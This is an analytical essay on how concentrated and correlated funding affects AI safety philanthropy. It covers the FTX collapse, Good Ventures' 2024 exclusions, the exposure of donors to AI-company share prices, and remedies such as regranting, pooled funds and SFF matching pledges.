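Correlated funding leads to correlated outcomes when the people who control the money share a mistake and nobody else can make up for it. For example, Coefficient Giving has said it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI systems had made technical safety research more valuable, and in 2025 it was still catching up. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work independently. But that fund could fill only part of the gap, since even in 2025 it gave about a twenty-seventh as much as Coefficient Giving.

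Coefficient Giving also claims that it can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If one funder could pay for everything, it would move money until the last dollar did equal good everywhere. With logarithmic returns, closing the claimed gap would require two to five times as much funding for the neglected opportunities. The figure may be too high because Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors, but a funder has little reason to invent gaps in its own coverage.

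Several of the smaller funders use the same judges. Lightcone Commons has confirmed 15 evaluators. Among them, Mowshowitz and Soares were SFF Recommenders in 2025, Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh advises that fund. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme with Ajeya Cotra, who worked on Open Philanthropy's allocations between worldviews. If the errors of 15 evaluators had a correlation of 0.5, because they know the same people and read the same arguments, then by the formula above, averaging their opinions would reduce error only as much as averaging 1.9 independent ones.

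Advice is concentrated too. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Tuna and Moskovitz have no team there to check Coefficient Giving's recommendations. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which proposes a shared source of information for funders, says experienced grantmakers share their real opinions only in private conversations, so new grantmakers never hear them. Publishing those opinions would save work and might warn a new donor about a harmful project, but it would also make the donor more likely to repeat the experienced grantmakers' mistakes.

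In 2026, SFF tried another way of sharing advice by asking nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. SFF has named four of the nine, and three of those, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation, had received money from SFF in 2025. The panel gives some outside support to an evaluator who thinks a grant is harmful, but it cannot decide which grants are made, and some of its members are judging groups that compete with them for the same money.

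The organisers had more influence. They don't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, and in 2026 they declined to process some applications that evaluators had recommended, so one Recommender's enthusiastic support is no longer always enough to get a grant. Such a policy can also affect every confrontational campaign in the round, even if the Recommenders disagree about which ones are good.

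Experienced staff are as concentrated as the money. By Manifund's estimates, Coefficient Giving has 75 of the roughly 140 full-time staff at the funders in the table, or 54%. The OpenAI Foundation has named only three people on its AI resilience team, so it will have to hire, and most people with relevant experience work for existing funders. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, moved to the foundation in July 2026. People who change employers bring their habits and contacts as well as useful knowledge.

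Research on science gives some reason to worry about concentrated funding. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans checked published claims about how drugs affect genes against a large separate set of experiments. Claims from communities with overlapping authors and similar methods held up less often than claims from independent teams with more varied methods. But they studied who did the research, not who paid for it, so their result applies to AI safety funding only to the extent that a dominant funder makes researchers work with the same people or use the same methods.

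### Applicants who write for the main funder

An applicant can add to the correlation without any pressure from a funder. Suppose a group is choosing which of two plans to submit to a large funder and a small one, which decide independently. It thinks its favourite plan would do 10 units of good, and each funder has a 20% chance of supporting it. The other plan would do only 7 units, but the large funder has a 60% chance of supporting it and the small one 20%. The favourite has a 36% chance of getting money from at least one funder, for an expected value of 3.6 units. The other plan has a 68% chance, for an expected value of about 4.8. A group that cares only about doing good should therefore submit the second plan, even though it thinks the first is better.

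If 50 groups reason this way, the large funder's staff will read 50 proposals that fit their own view of AI. They may take this as evidence that the field agrees with them, even though the applicants have only predicted what the staff would like.

One adviser to wealthy donors recalls charities asking in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. The adviser wants more large funders and earns money by advising donors, and the charities may not have worked on AI. But AI safety groups probably ask the same question sometimes, given how much of their money comes from one funder.

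Some tailoring is deliberate. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start AI safety organisations, with a list of projects it wants to fund. Funding ranges from $200,000 for a new idea to over $200 million for an organisation ready to grow. This is sensible if the staff have correctly identified what the field lacks, since founders can save months by starting with a plan that somebody will fund. If the list is wrong, every organisation started because of it will share the mistake, and those organisations may exist for years.

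### Do SFF and Coefficient Giving fund the same groups?

A rough test of independence is whether different funders choose the same recipients. SFF's ten largest grants in 2025 went to the AI Futures Project, the AI Policy Institute, MIRI, SecureDNA, Lightcone Infrastructure, Palisade Research, RAND, PIBBSS, FAR.AI and the Tarbell Center. At least four of these (MIRI, Lightcone, RAND and FAR.AI) have also received money from Coefficient Giving, in some cases before it changed its name. Those four received a little over a third of the $13 million SFF gave the ten.

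The count of four is a minimum, because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish every grant. But past support is weak evidence of how much the two funders overlap now, because Good Ventures has since stopped funding MIRI and Lightcone. Without those two, the overlap falls to RAND and FAR.AI, which received 15% of the money.

The overlap is even smaller in the other direction. In its 2025 appeal to other donors, Coefficient Giving cites examples of its successes involving ten grantees or projects, including Redwood Research, Epoch AI and BlueDot Impact. Only two of the ten, RAND and MATS (which trains alignment researchers), appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list. They received $1.3 million, less than 4% of that round.

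The two funders therefore seem to support fairly different groups, so a grantee is less likely to lose both at once. The difference in grantees is weaker evidence that the funders judge groups differently. SFF's Recommenders may think highly of Redwood but leave its funding to Coefficient Giving, or Redwood may not have applied. Two funders who agreed about everything would have no grantees in common if they divided the work sensibly. Similarly, a shared grantee may only mean that two careful evaluators independently recognised good work.

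Coefficient Giving's doubts about some of SFF's grantees are better evidence of independent judgement, because they concern the same groups. A proper test would compare both funders' ratings of the same applications, including those that both rejected. Those rejections matter most for finding shared mistakes, because a good project that both funders turn down may never start, leaving no results to show that they were wrong.

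## Events that hit many grantees at once

Twice in recent years, many AI safety groups lost a funder at the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, which ended its foundation's grants, and Good Ventures stopped funding certain areas in 2024. A fall in the stock market could cause a third shock, because much of the money the field now expects is in shares of AI companies.

### The FTX collapse

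The Future Fund gave away money from FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had pledged to donate his fortune. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 amid allegations of fraud. The fund's leaders resigned together and wrote that it probably could not honour many of its grants, as Fortune (2022) reported.

FTX and its executives had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations connected with AI, according to *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*. This total overstates what AI safety groups stood to lose, since $500 million was an investment in Anthropic. The other organisations shared a little over $30 million, an average of roughly $400,000 each. Outside AI research, grants from FTX's fund included $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview Philanthropy. Longview makes grants of its own, so the collapse could also hurt groups that had never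 applied to FTX.

Some grantees never received what the fund had promised them. One doctoral student at Cambridge had to drop out, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Others had received their money but might have to give it back. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company reclaim some payments it made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. In February 2023, FTX told people who had received its payments to return them by the end of the month.

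Such a demand, known as a clawback, can do more damage than an ordinary loss of funding. Suppose a group received $400,000 from FTX in September 2022 and spent half of it on salaries. If it has to repay the full sum, $200,000 must come from other donors' money. A second funder helps such a group survive, but some of that funder's money then goes to FTX's creditors.

FTX's lawyers went after the largest donations first and concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing. They recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, an average of at most $1.4 million each. These were non-profits of all kinds, and nobody seems to have published a count of the AI safety groups that lost money. The forum post *FTX examiner report* mentions many recipients of less than $50,000 who had gotten repayment letters. The deadline for new claims passed in November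 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A cautious grantee may therefore have kept money in reserve for two years, even if FTX never sued.

Open Philanthropy invited grantees affected by FTX's collapse to apply for help. It recorded $753,162 for individuals' career transitions and listed its grants to affected organisations separately. This support helped people, but it also made the field more dependent on Good Ventures. Moskovitz later wrote that FTX's arrival had made him feel the field was gaining a plurality of funders, and that he became "quite fixated" on the subject once FTX was gone.

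The variety of the Future Fund's grants did not protect any of its grantees, because the loss did not depend on whether their strategies worked. A group was safer if it had another funder and had received nothing from FTX in the previous three months. Even groups that had never taken FTX's money suffered some harm to their reputations. Many of them had ties to the effective altruism movement, which The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* describes as nearly discredited.

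### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, enter no new causes in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures said that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

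The announcement didn't list the areas. Berger named one in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a forum post. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore whether digital minds could matter morally, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund this. A commenter said the other areas they knew of were wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. An update in October 2025 suggests that the limits also affected right-of-centre AI policy and some research on the long-run future.

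Good Ventures' stated reason was that it had expanded too quickly for its leaders to have time to engage properly with everything they funded. In the discussion, Moskovitz said that money was less scarce for him than energy, attention and political influence. After thinking about insect welfare for a long time, he was still not convinced that it should be funded ahead of work on chickens, cows or pigs. Such areas each cost little, but there were more of them every year, and he felt accountable for every one.

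Moskovitz also doubted that he could avoid blame by leaving decisions to others. In 2019 his and Tuna's philanthropy had made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but people in the city still held the grant against him. He first tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, but that failed because he couldn't predict which grants he would regret and didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He therefore chose broad exclusions and accepted that they would rule out some good work.

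Many commenters thought the real reason for the cuts was public relations. Moskovitz agreed that reputation was part of it but thought that description was too narrow. One commenter pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press had concerned work that Good Ventures would keep funding, such as research on extinction risk from AI. If so, the cuts would do little for the donors' reputation, but could still spare them from defending work they only half believed in.

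When Open Philanthropy's donors objected to a grant that its staff favoured, the donors' view prevailed, and it could rule out a whole category of grants at once. The effect probably went beyond the excluded categories, because staff who have to guess a donor's reaction will turn down some grants that the donor would have accepted. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Habryka has argued that since about 2023 a grant has needed to be *obviously* low in reputational risk, because staff and donors communicated poorly. Open Philanthropy sent a written response but declined to join the recorded discussion. Moskovitz acknowledged that his decisions had an unintended chilling effect.

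### Who replaced the money

Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's non-profit, is the best-documented case in AI safety. It runs the discussion site LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and a conference campus in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had already declined to fund its projects other than LessWrong, and the 2024 decision excluded Lightcone altogether. Habryka objected that the decision blacklisted a community and its methods, since Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still counted as a priority. Moskovitz replied that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, even if funding it seemed to do good on balance.

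Lightcone turned to SFF, which recommended $1.3 million for it in 2025, and to individual donors. In December 2025 it still needed about $2 million for the coming year. In *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, Habryka (2025) wrote that many of Lightcone's earlier institutional funders had stopped or cut their support because of political or institutional constraints, even though they still thought its work was cost-effective. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, but it is consistent with Good Ventures' own statement. Moskovitz's tentative offer to the first round of Lightcone Commons would bring Habryka's non-profit about $150,000 in fees.

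Good Ventures had supported much of the recent work of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, including studies of shrimp and farmed insects. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure replacement funding.

In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again and to consider more right-of-centre AI policy case by case. A group working on digital minds would have needed 16 months of funding from other sources to survive until then.

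Diversity protected most of Open Philanthropy's portfolio, since over 95% of the money continued and the AI safety budget kept growing, but it didn't help the groups that Good Ventures dropped. A 5% cut spread evenly over 100 equal grantees would be small for each, but the same cut applied to only five of them would take away all their funding. Shrimp welfare, digital minds and a web forum share no premise about the world, so a funder who measured correlation by strategy would have treated them as independent bets. They all lost funding because the same two donors found them tiring to defend.

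Lightcone's survival shows the value of a donor with different tastes, here Tallinn. But Habryka says Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from building SFF and Lightspeed Grants, a similar programme meant to help donors beyond Tallinn give money away. Moskovitz said he was sorry if this had happened and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes its growing work with other funders as a major change of direction.

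### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP closed in 2025, but Good Ventures had no support to withdraw from it because Open Philanthropy had turned it down. CAIP attributed its closure to its hiring and to funders' high standards.

The donors' wariness of political controversy may have made Open Philanthropy less willing to fund CAIP, but nothing published about the rejection shows this. CAIP's closure is better evidence of correlated judgement among funders. If several funders rely on people with similar backgrounds, a political group can fail to persuade any of them, even without a scandal or a change of policy at any funder.

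### Wealth from AI companies

The people who build AI are likely to be the next large source of money for AI safety. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) values their combined stake, about 10% of the company, at nearly $150 billion at the offer price. The pledge would come to about $120 billion.

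Employees have also promised shares to charities of their choice. Anthropic will add three shares for each share that longer-serving employees give, and one for each share that newer employees give. Separately, it has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate by the technology site TechCrunch that these three sources could together be worth up to $156 billion.

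All these figures depend on the share price. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on November 19, 2026, opening at $111.50 and closing that day at $97.17. By the fourth day they had closed below the offer price, but they had recovered to $110.76 on December 1, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* gives a price of $121.04 on December 3.

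The table shows the pledges' value in billions of dollars at the offer price and at that later price. The founders' pledge may overlap with the employees' pledges, so adding the rows could count some money twice.

| Source | At $83 | At $121 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | 120 | 175 | Founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year |
| Public Benefit Fund | 71 | 103 | No political contributions or lobbying |
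| Employees' pledges | 20 | 29 | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |
| Company match | 46 | 67 | Depends on employees giving what they pledged |

The founders' pledge alone gained at least $55 billion on paper in nine days, about 30 times what all the funders in Manifund's list expected to give to AI safety in 2026. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that employees will favour effective altruist and AI safety organisations, but the Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

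The Public Benefit Fund is even more exposed to the share price than the other sources. It may receive another 2% of the company each time the valuation rises by more than half from its baseline. The first threshold is about $124.50 a share, only 3% above the price on December 3. A small further rise would add over $40 billion to the fund if it receives those extra shares.

OpenAI probably won't go public before 2027 and is reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. A 1% change in that valuation would be $12.5 billion, so even modest changes could far exceed the $250 million that Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give in 2026.

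### A shared exposure

If AI companies do badly, several of these budgets will shrink together. In early October 2026, for example, before Anthropic's listing, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth $2 trillion. After a briefing on its finances and a sharp fall in technology shares on November 5, some were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion.

Anthropic's spending commitments could magnify a downturn. It has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the first year's payments. But if customers spent less than Anthropic expects, most of these costs would remain, and shareholders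 would bear the shortfall.

The field's exposure to AI share prices is moderate so far. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million and Tallinn's $34 million through SFF make up about 15% of the giving that Manifund expects in 2026. Some of Tallinn's money comes from elsewhere, while some of the other funders' donors may own AI shares. If 1% of the $156 billion reported by TechCrunch reached AI safety each year and other giving stayed the same, AI wealth would supply about 54% of the field's money. Halving AI share prices would then cut the field's budget by 27%, as much as if Coefficient Giving had halved its grants in 2026.

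Choosing a different cause may offer little protection. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes charities for wild animals and other neglected causes preparing for money from AI employees. If these donors replace what Good Ventures withdrew in 2024, funding for shrimp welfare will rise and fall with the price of AI shares, although shrimp farming has almost nothing to do with AI.

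No crash has yet tested whether diverse grants would protect anyone. Technical research, policy work and animal welfare could all lose money at once if their funding depended on AI shares. A charity would be safer with cash reserves, donors who hold other kinds of wealth, or donors who sell their AI shares soon after they are allowed to.

### Mission hedging

One argument for leaving the money in AI shares is *mission hedging*, which means investing in something that does well when the problem a donor cares about gets worse. Tallinn has made this argument for his own shares. The argument is weaker for a whole field whose donors mostly hold such shares, because fast AI progress would make them all rich at once and each extra dollar would do less good.

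Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, returns are logarithmic, and safety work matters twice as much if progress is fast. Let F and S be the field's budget, in billions of dollars, under fast and slow progress. The expected good is

½ (2 ln F + ln S).

If the field's budget is F under fast progress and S under slow progress, an extra dollar is worth 2/F in the fast case and 1/S in the slow case. These are equal when F is twice S, so the field should aim to have twice as much money in the fast case. Suppose AI shares would give the field $6 billion if progress is fast and $1 billion if it is slow, while ordinary investments would give it $3.5 billion either way. The average budget is $3.5 billion with either investment.

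| What the field holds | Budget if fast | Budget if slow | Extra money needed to match the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI shares | $6.0 billion | $1.0 billion | 12% |
| Only ordinary investments | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | 6% |
| 47% AI shares (the best mix) | $4.7 billion | $2.3 billion | None |

Some hedging is better than none here, but holding only AI shares is worse than not hedging at all. This result depends on how much more urgent safety work becomes under fast progress. If it mattered ten times as much, the field should hold only AI shares. So the disagreement is partly about AI itself. Someone who thinks money would be nearly useless under slow progress should welcome an exposure to AI shares that would worry someone who expects safety work to take decades.

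Mission hedging also assumes that share prices follow the danger. They may over many years, but investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell by up to 45% in about a month, and the danger from AI surely did not. Anthropic's shares could also fall while the technology keeps advancing, because a competitor overtakes it or because lenders become unwilling to keep financing expensive data centres. A serious accident could be worse still for the hedge, because it might push AI shares down just when governments most wanted advice on what to do.

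### Donors who lose when a campaign wins

Donors with AI shares also have a financial reason to avoid grantees who want to restrict AI. Suppose an employee has worked at Anthropic long enough to qualify for the three-to-one match and pledges $5 million in shares. Charities would then expect $20 million. If a campaign won a halt that cut the share price by 60% before the transfer, those charities would lose $12 million. Even an employee who cared nothing for personal wealth would have to weigh that loss against the benefits of a halt.

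Donors who favour a halt can accept the loss, but it gives those with doubts about a halt another reason to fund something else. The Public Benefit Fund's rules already exclude some of this work because they bar support for political contributions or lobbying, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

Groups that campaign for a halt may therefore get little AI wealth in good years, so they would also have less to lose in a crash. A successful halt would give alignment researchers who rely on AI wealth more time to do their work, but it could greatly reduce their funding.

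## Regranting, matching and new large funders as remedies

Losing one source of money does less damage to a grantee that has others, and one funder's bad judgement matters less when other people can also make grants. Most proposed remedies help with only one of these problems. Regranting gives more people a say over the same donor's money, while a pooled fund collects money from many donors and lets a few people spend it.

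### More people spending one donor's money

The FTX Future Fund ran the largest trial of regranting in this field. Its staff wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022) that 21 part-time grantmakers would get budgets, typically of $250,000 to a few million dollars, which would expire after six months. These regranters had to find projects, talk to the people behind them and recommend grants. The staff then checked each recommendation, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. They were less likely to approve money for organisations that other funders already knew, because they wanted to support new work.

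By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund had given budgets to more than 100 regranters and set aside over $100 million for them. The regranters had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Eleven large grants accounted for $23 million of that, and more than half of the regranters had made no grants.

The staff were pleased with the early results. They usually approved grants within 72 hours, and the programme took less than half as much of their time per dollar as their open call for applications. One regranter read a law student's paper on biological weapons and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to choose it over an offer from a law firm.

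The staff thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects. But they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regranter, and only about $6 million went to projects they might have turned down. So the programme did much more to help the fund find projects than to broaden the range of opinions behind its grants. The regranters' pay also depended partly on whether the fund later supported the same projects, which gave them a reason to predict what the staff would like.

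A regranter did not need the other regranters' consent to back a project, but the staff could still stop the grant. In an early assessment of their own programme, the staff reported few harmful proposals and admitted that their caution might have made them miss some good ones. They planned a more systematic review for October 2022, and FTX collapsed the next month. The programme had more than 100 regranters with different networks and opinions, but all of them depended on the same fortune for funding.

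### Manifund's smaller version

Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. Its first ten regranters for 2025 included employees of Google DeepMind, METR and Longview (Manifund, 2025). Each had at least $100,000 to grant, mainly to new projects that needed $5,000 to $50,000. The money can arrive within a week. Manifund asked the regranters to look for projects that larger funders didn't know about, because neither it nor its donors wanted to replace Open Philanthropy's money.

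The programme's public record, Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, lists 331 grants by 22 people, worth $5.1 million in total. In the annual cycle that began in April 2025, regranters made 146 grants worth about $2 million, an average of just under $14,000. But the eight projects with the most funding received more than half of the money, and seven of them had grants from more than one regranter. Five regranters gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which researches how to handle the arrival of superintelligence. Four gave a total of $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure.

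SFF also recommended money for both organisations in 2025, so they were already known to funders. Still, two of the four regranters who funded Lightcone explained that it has trouble getting money from the usual funders. Regranting can therefore help a group that large funders know well and have decided not to support.

Manifund justifies the programme by arguing that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible because a researcher may know of two or three excellent small projects that nobody at a large foundation has heard of. The evidence is mostly a list of successes in Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising appeal. Apart from Timaeus, one of the best examples is a $7,200 grant that paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised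 more than $2 million. Another is Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their users, although Manifund concedes that Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given Apollo $2 million.

Manifund chose its examples by asking an AI system to rank all its past grants and using six of the top eight. This is a reasonable way to find successes, but it can't show whether regranters do better on average than professional grantmakers. To find that out, someone would have to compare every grant in the programme, including the failures, with what a foundation would have done with the same $5 million.

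For 2026, Manifund wanted to raise between $2 million and $5 million. With the larger sum, it would give 15 proven regranters $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. In *Why self-fund your regranting*, it also invites anyone who can donate at least $50,000 to become a regranter with their own money. This adds sources of money as well as decision-makers. However, Manifund says many of its best regranters have worked at AI companies, and it most hopes that these people will fund part of their own budgets. Joel Becker, who made some of the largest grants in the 2025 cycle while at METR, now works at Anthropic, according to Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*. Budgets funded by such people will partly depend on AI share prices.

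The recipient of an ordinary grant can also regrant part of it. Resolution will spend a small part of its $160 million on alignment research elsewhere and on services that the whole field uses. Its staff will choose those projects, but Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding Resolution, the groups Resolution supports would lose money at the same time.

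### Many donors and few managers

Pooled funds protect grantees from the loss of any one donor. If ten donors contribute equally and one leaves, the fund loses a tenth of its income. However, a fund with only one manager may have to delay every grant if that manager leaves.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) comes close to this extreme. It has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, and JueYan Zhang runs it with a staff of about one. According to an old draft profile by Manifold Markets (2025), its donors give away $100,000 to $10 million a year, and the fund takes no formal applications, so Zhang approaches projects or they approach him. This lets him act quickly and use unusual methods, such as a $400,000 loan to the research group Ink & Switch. But he makes the fund's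 final decisions, so an applicant he rejects has to look elsewhere, though a donor who disagrees with him can give directly. He has also served as one of SFF's Speculators, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, but any other Speculator could still let that applicant into an SFF round.

A change of management at a fund can affect grantees even if the donors stay. When the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, was in transition in 2026, Manifund warned that payments might be late. Late payment is a serious problem for a researcher living on a six-month grant. EA Funds runs the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and expects a few successful grants to make up for many failures, so the fund's results depend heavily on whether a very small staff can recognise them.

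Longview has more staff and lets donors choose between a fund for frontier AI and one for digital minds, but Longview still chooses the grants within each fund.

A pooled fund may also come under the control of one group of its donors. Tallinn, several foundations and the AI companies support the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally administered. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, the Frontier Model Forum took over, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The forum, whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, now manages money meant partly for independent evaluations of frontier AI, including its members' own products.

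Some pools also pay into other pools. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for alignment research. According to the institute, the project's supporters include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several technology companies, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, or about a fifth. Someone who gives to AISTOF may therefore be relying on Zhang to choose grants, and in this case Zhang has delegated that choice to the institute.

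### Pledges that outside donors must unlock

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025, partly to help its grantees find more donors. Tallinn pays these pledges only if a grantee raises money elsewhere. They made up $9.71 million of the round's $34.33 million, or 28%. Of this, $0.88 million had started as speculation grants.

Applicants set their own matching terms, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. They state how much they want without conditions, how much they hope to raise and by when, and they pick a matching rate between 0.25x and 4x. MIRI chose 1x for its pledge of $1,392,000, so it had to raise the same amount by the end of 2025 to collect the full pledge. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose 3x for $270,000, so it needed only $90,000 from others by June 2026. A group that raises less still gets a match at its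 chosen rate on the money it does raise.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 29 matching pledges worth $8.83 million, not counting the former speculation grants. To claim all of it, the groups would need to raise about $15.4 million from other donors. Four of them chose the lowest matching rate, 0.25x, and would have to raise $9.1 million of that.

Groups accept a low rate because the S-process rewards it. The software first calculates what each applicant would get without matching, and then how much more good the outside money would do. It raises the Recommenders' curves in proportion and runs the simulation again. Suppose the value of another dollar to a group falls in a straight line from *a* to zero at *c* = $1 million. The first *x* dollars are then worth

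a(x − x²/2c).

If the group gets $300,000, this comes to 255a, with amounts in thousands of dollars. The table shows what happens if the group takes the whole sum as a pledge and raises enough to claim it all.

| | 1x | 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Outside donations needed | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Total the group receives | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Value of that total | 420a | 320a |
| Increase in the Recommenders' curves | 65% | 25% |

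The increase makes sense only if the pledge causes the outside donations. If donors would have given the same $300,000 anyway, the pledge adds nothing and the right increase is zero. Even then, a 1x pledge would move a group whose first dollar the Recommenders valued at 6 ahead of a group whose first dollar they valued at 9.

SFF's rules don't require the outside money to be new. A donation that arrives after the pledge counts even if the donor promised it earlier or has never heard of the pledge. Tallinn's own money doesn't count, and an applicant can choose to exclude a regular donor, but a group could still claim its whole pledge without attracting any new supporters.

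Even a donor who responds to the pledge may be moving a gift from another AI safety group. Suppose half of the $1,392,000 that MIRI needed would have come anyway, 30% came from donors who gave less to similar groups, and 20% was new to the field. AI safety would then gain about $278,000, while the other groups would lose about $418,000. Similarly, if Tallinn would otherwise spend an unclaimed pledge on a different AI safety group, outside donors influence who gets his money but not how much he gives. To find out how much matching adds, SFF would need to compare groups that had pledges with similar groups that didn't, and ask donors what else they would have done with the money.

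Matching has one advantage when evaluators disagree about harm. A Recommender who strongly favors a campaign can win it a pledge over a colleague's objections, but the campaign receives the money only if someone outside the round also donates. This is a weak check, because one rich donor can meet the whole match.

### Why an outsider's dollar might do more good

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), Coefficient Giving asked for competition from other donors and claimed that they could find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. If so, something must stop Good Ventures from moving its own money to those grants.

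Coefficient Giving gives four reasons why more funders would help. One is that Good Ventures declines some good opportunities. Another is that policy groups need donors who suit their politics or location. For example, a right-of-centre group benefits from visibly right-of-centre money, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. Both are good reasons, because Good Ventures can't solve either problem by spending more.

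The other two reasons don't explain it. Coefficient Giving hopes new funders will correct its blind spots, but it can't recommend grants whose value it doesn't see. It also points out that climate change gets about 20 times as much philanthropic money as AI safety, but that is a reason for anyone, including Good Ventures, to give more to AI safety.

Grantees that limit their dependence on Good Ventures could produce much of the gap on their own. Let Good Ventures' marginal dollar do 1 unit of good, and let the next dollar to a certain group do *v* units. The group accepts a dollar from Good Ventures only when someone else also gives it a dollar. An outside dollar therefore does *v* units of good directly and lets Good Ventures move a dollar from its margin to the group, which adds *v* − 1. The total is

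2v − 1.

This equals 2 when *v* is 1.5 and 5 when *v* is 3. So the groups need to be only 1.5 to 3 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant. Coefficient Giving has occasionally made this kind of arrangement explicit by offering a 1:1 match.

The gap should shrink as other funders take the best opportunities. The late 2024 forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* predicted that the most pressing gaps would probably be better covered within a couple of years. Several funders have also grown a good deal since Coefficient Giving made its estimate.

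Anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year can ask Coefficient Giving for a custom portfolio, though this leaves much of the judgement with the same staff. Coefficient also refers donors to AISTOF and Longview, and says it is glad they give independent advice.

### A second Coefficient Giving

In 2026, the adviser who had heard charities ask what Coefficient Giving would think of their plans argued that two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice as big. He advises rich donors for a living and runs a global health fund that he hopes will grow from $3 million a year to as much as $100 million. He acknowledges the conflict of interest and asks readers to discount his argument accordingly.

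On Manifund's figures for 2026, the field's annual giving would rise by $1 billion if Coefficient Giving doubled its grants or if a second funder of the same size appeared. Doubling would leave the field about as concentrated as one with two equal funders, while adding a second funder would make it equivalent to one with between three and four. If the doubled Coefficient Giving then cut its grants in half, the field would lose more than a third of its money, compared with about 18% if one of the two same-sized funders did so.

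The adviser also thinks one organisation is unlikely to be good at every size of grant. A $100 million grant deserves months of investigation, while a new group asking for $100,000 may run out of money if the decision is slow. He doubts that a large funder can more than double its giving in a year, so a windfall from AI companies might sit unspent. Coefficient Giving expects its AI safety commitments to nearly triple in 2026. This counts against his limit, but he applies it to an organisation's total giving, and AI safety is only part of what Coefficient Giving funds.

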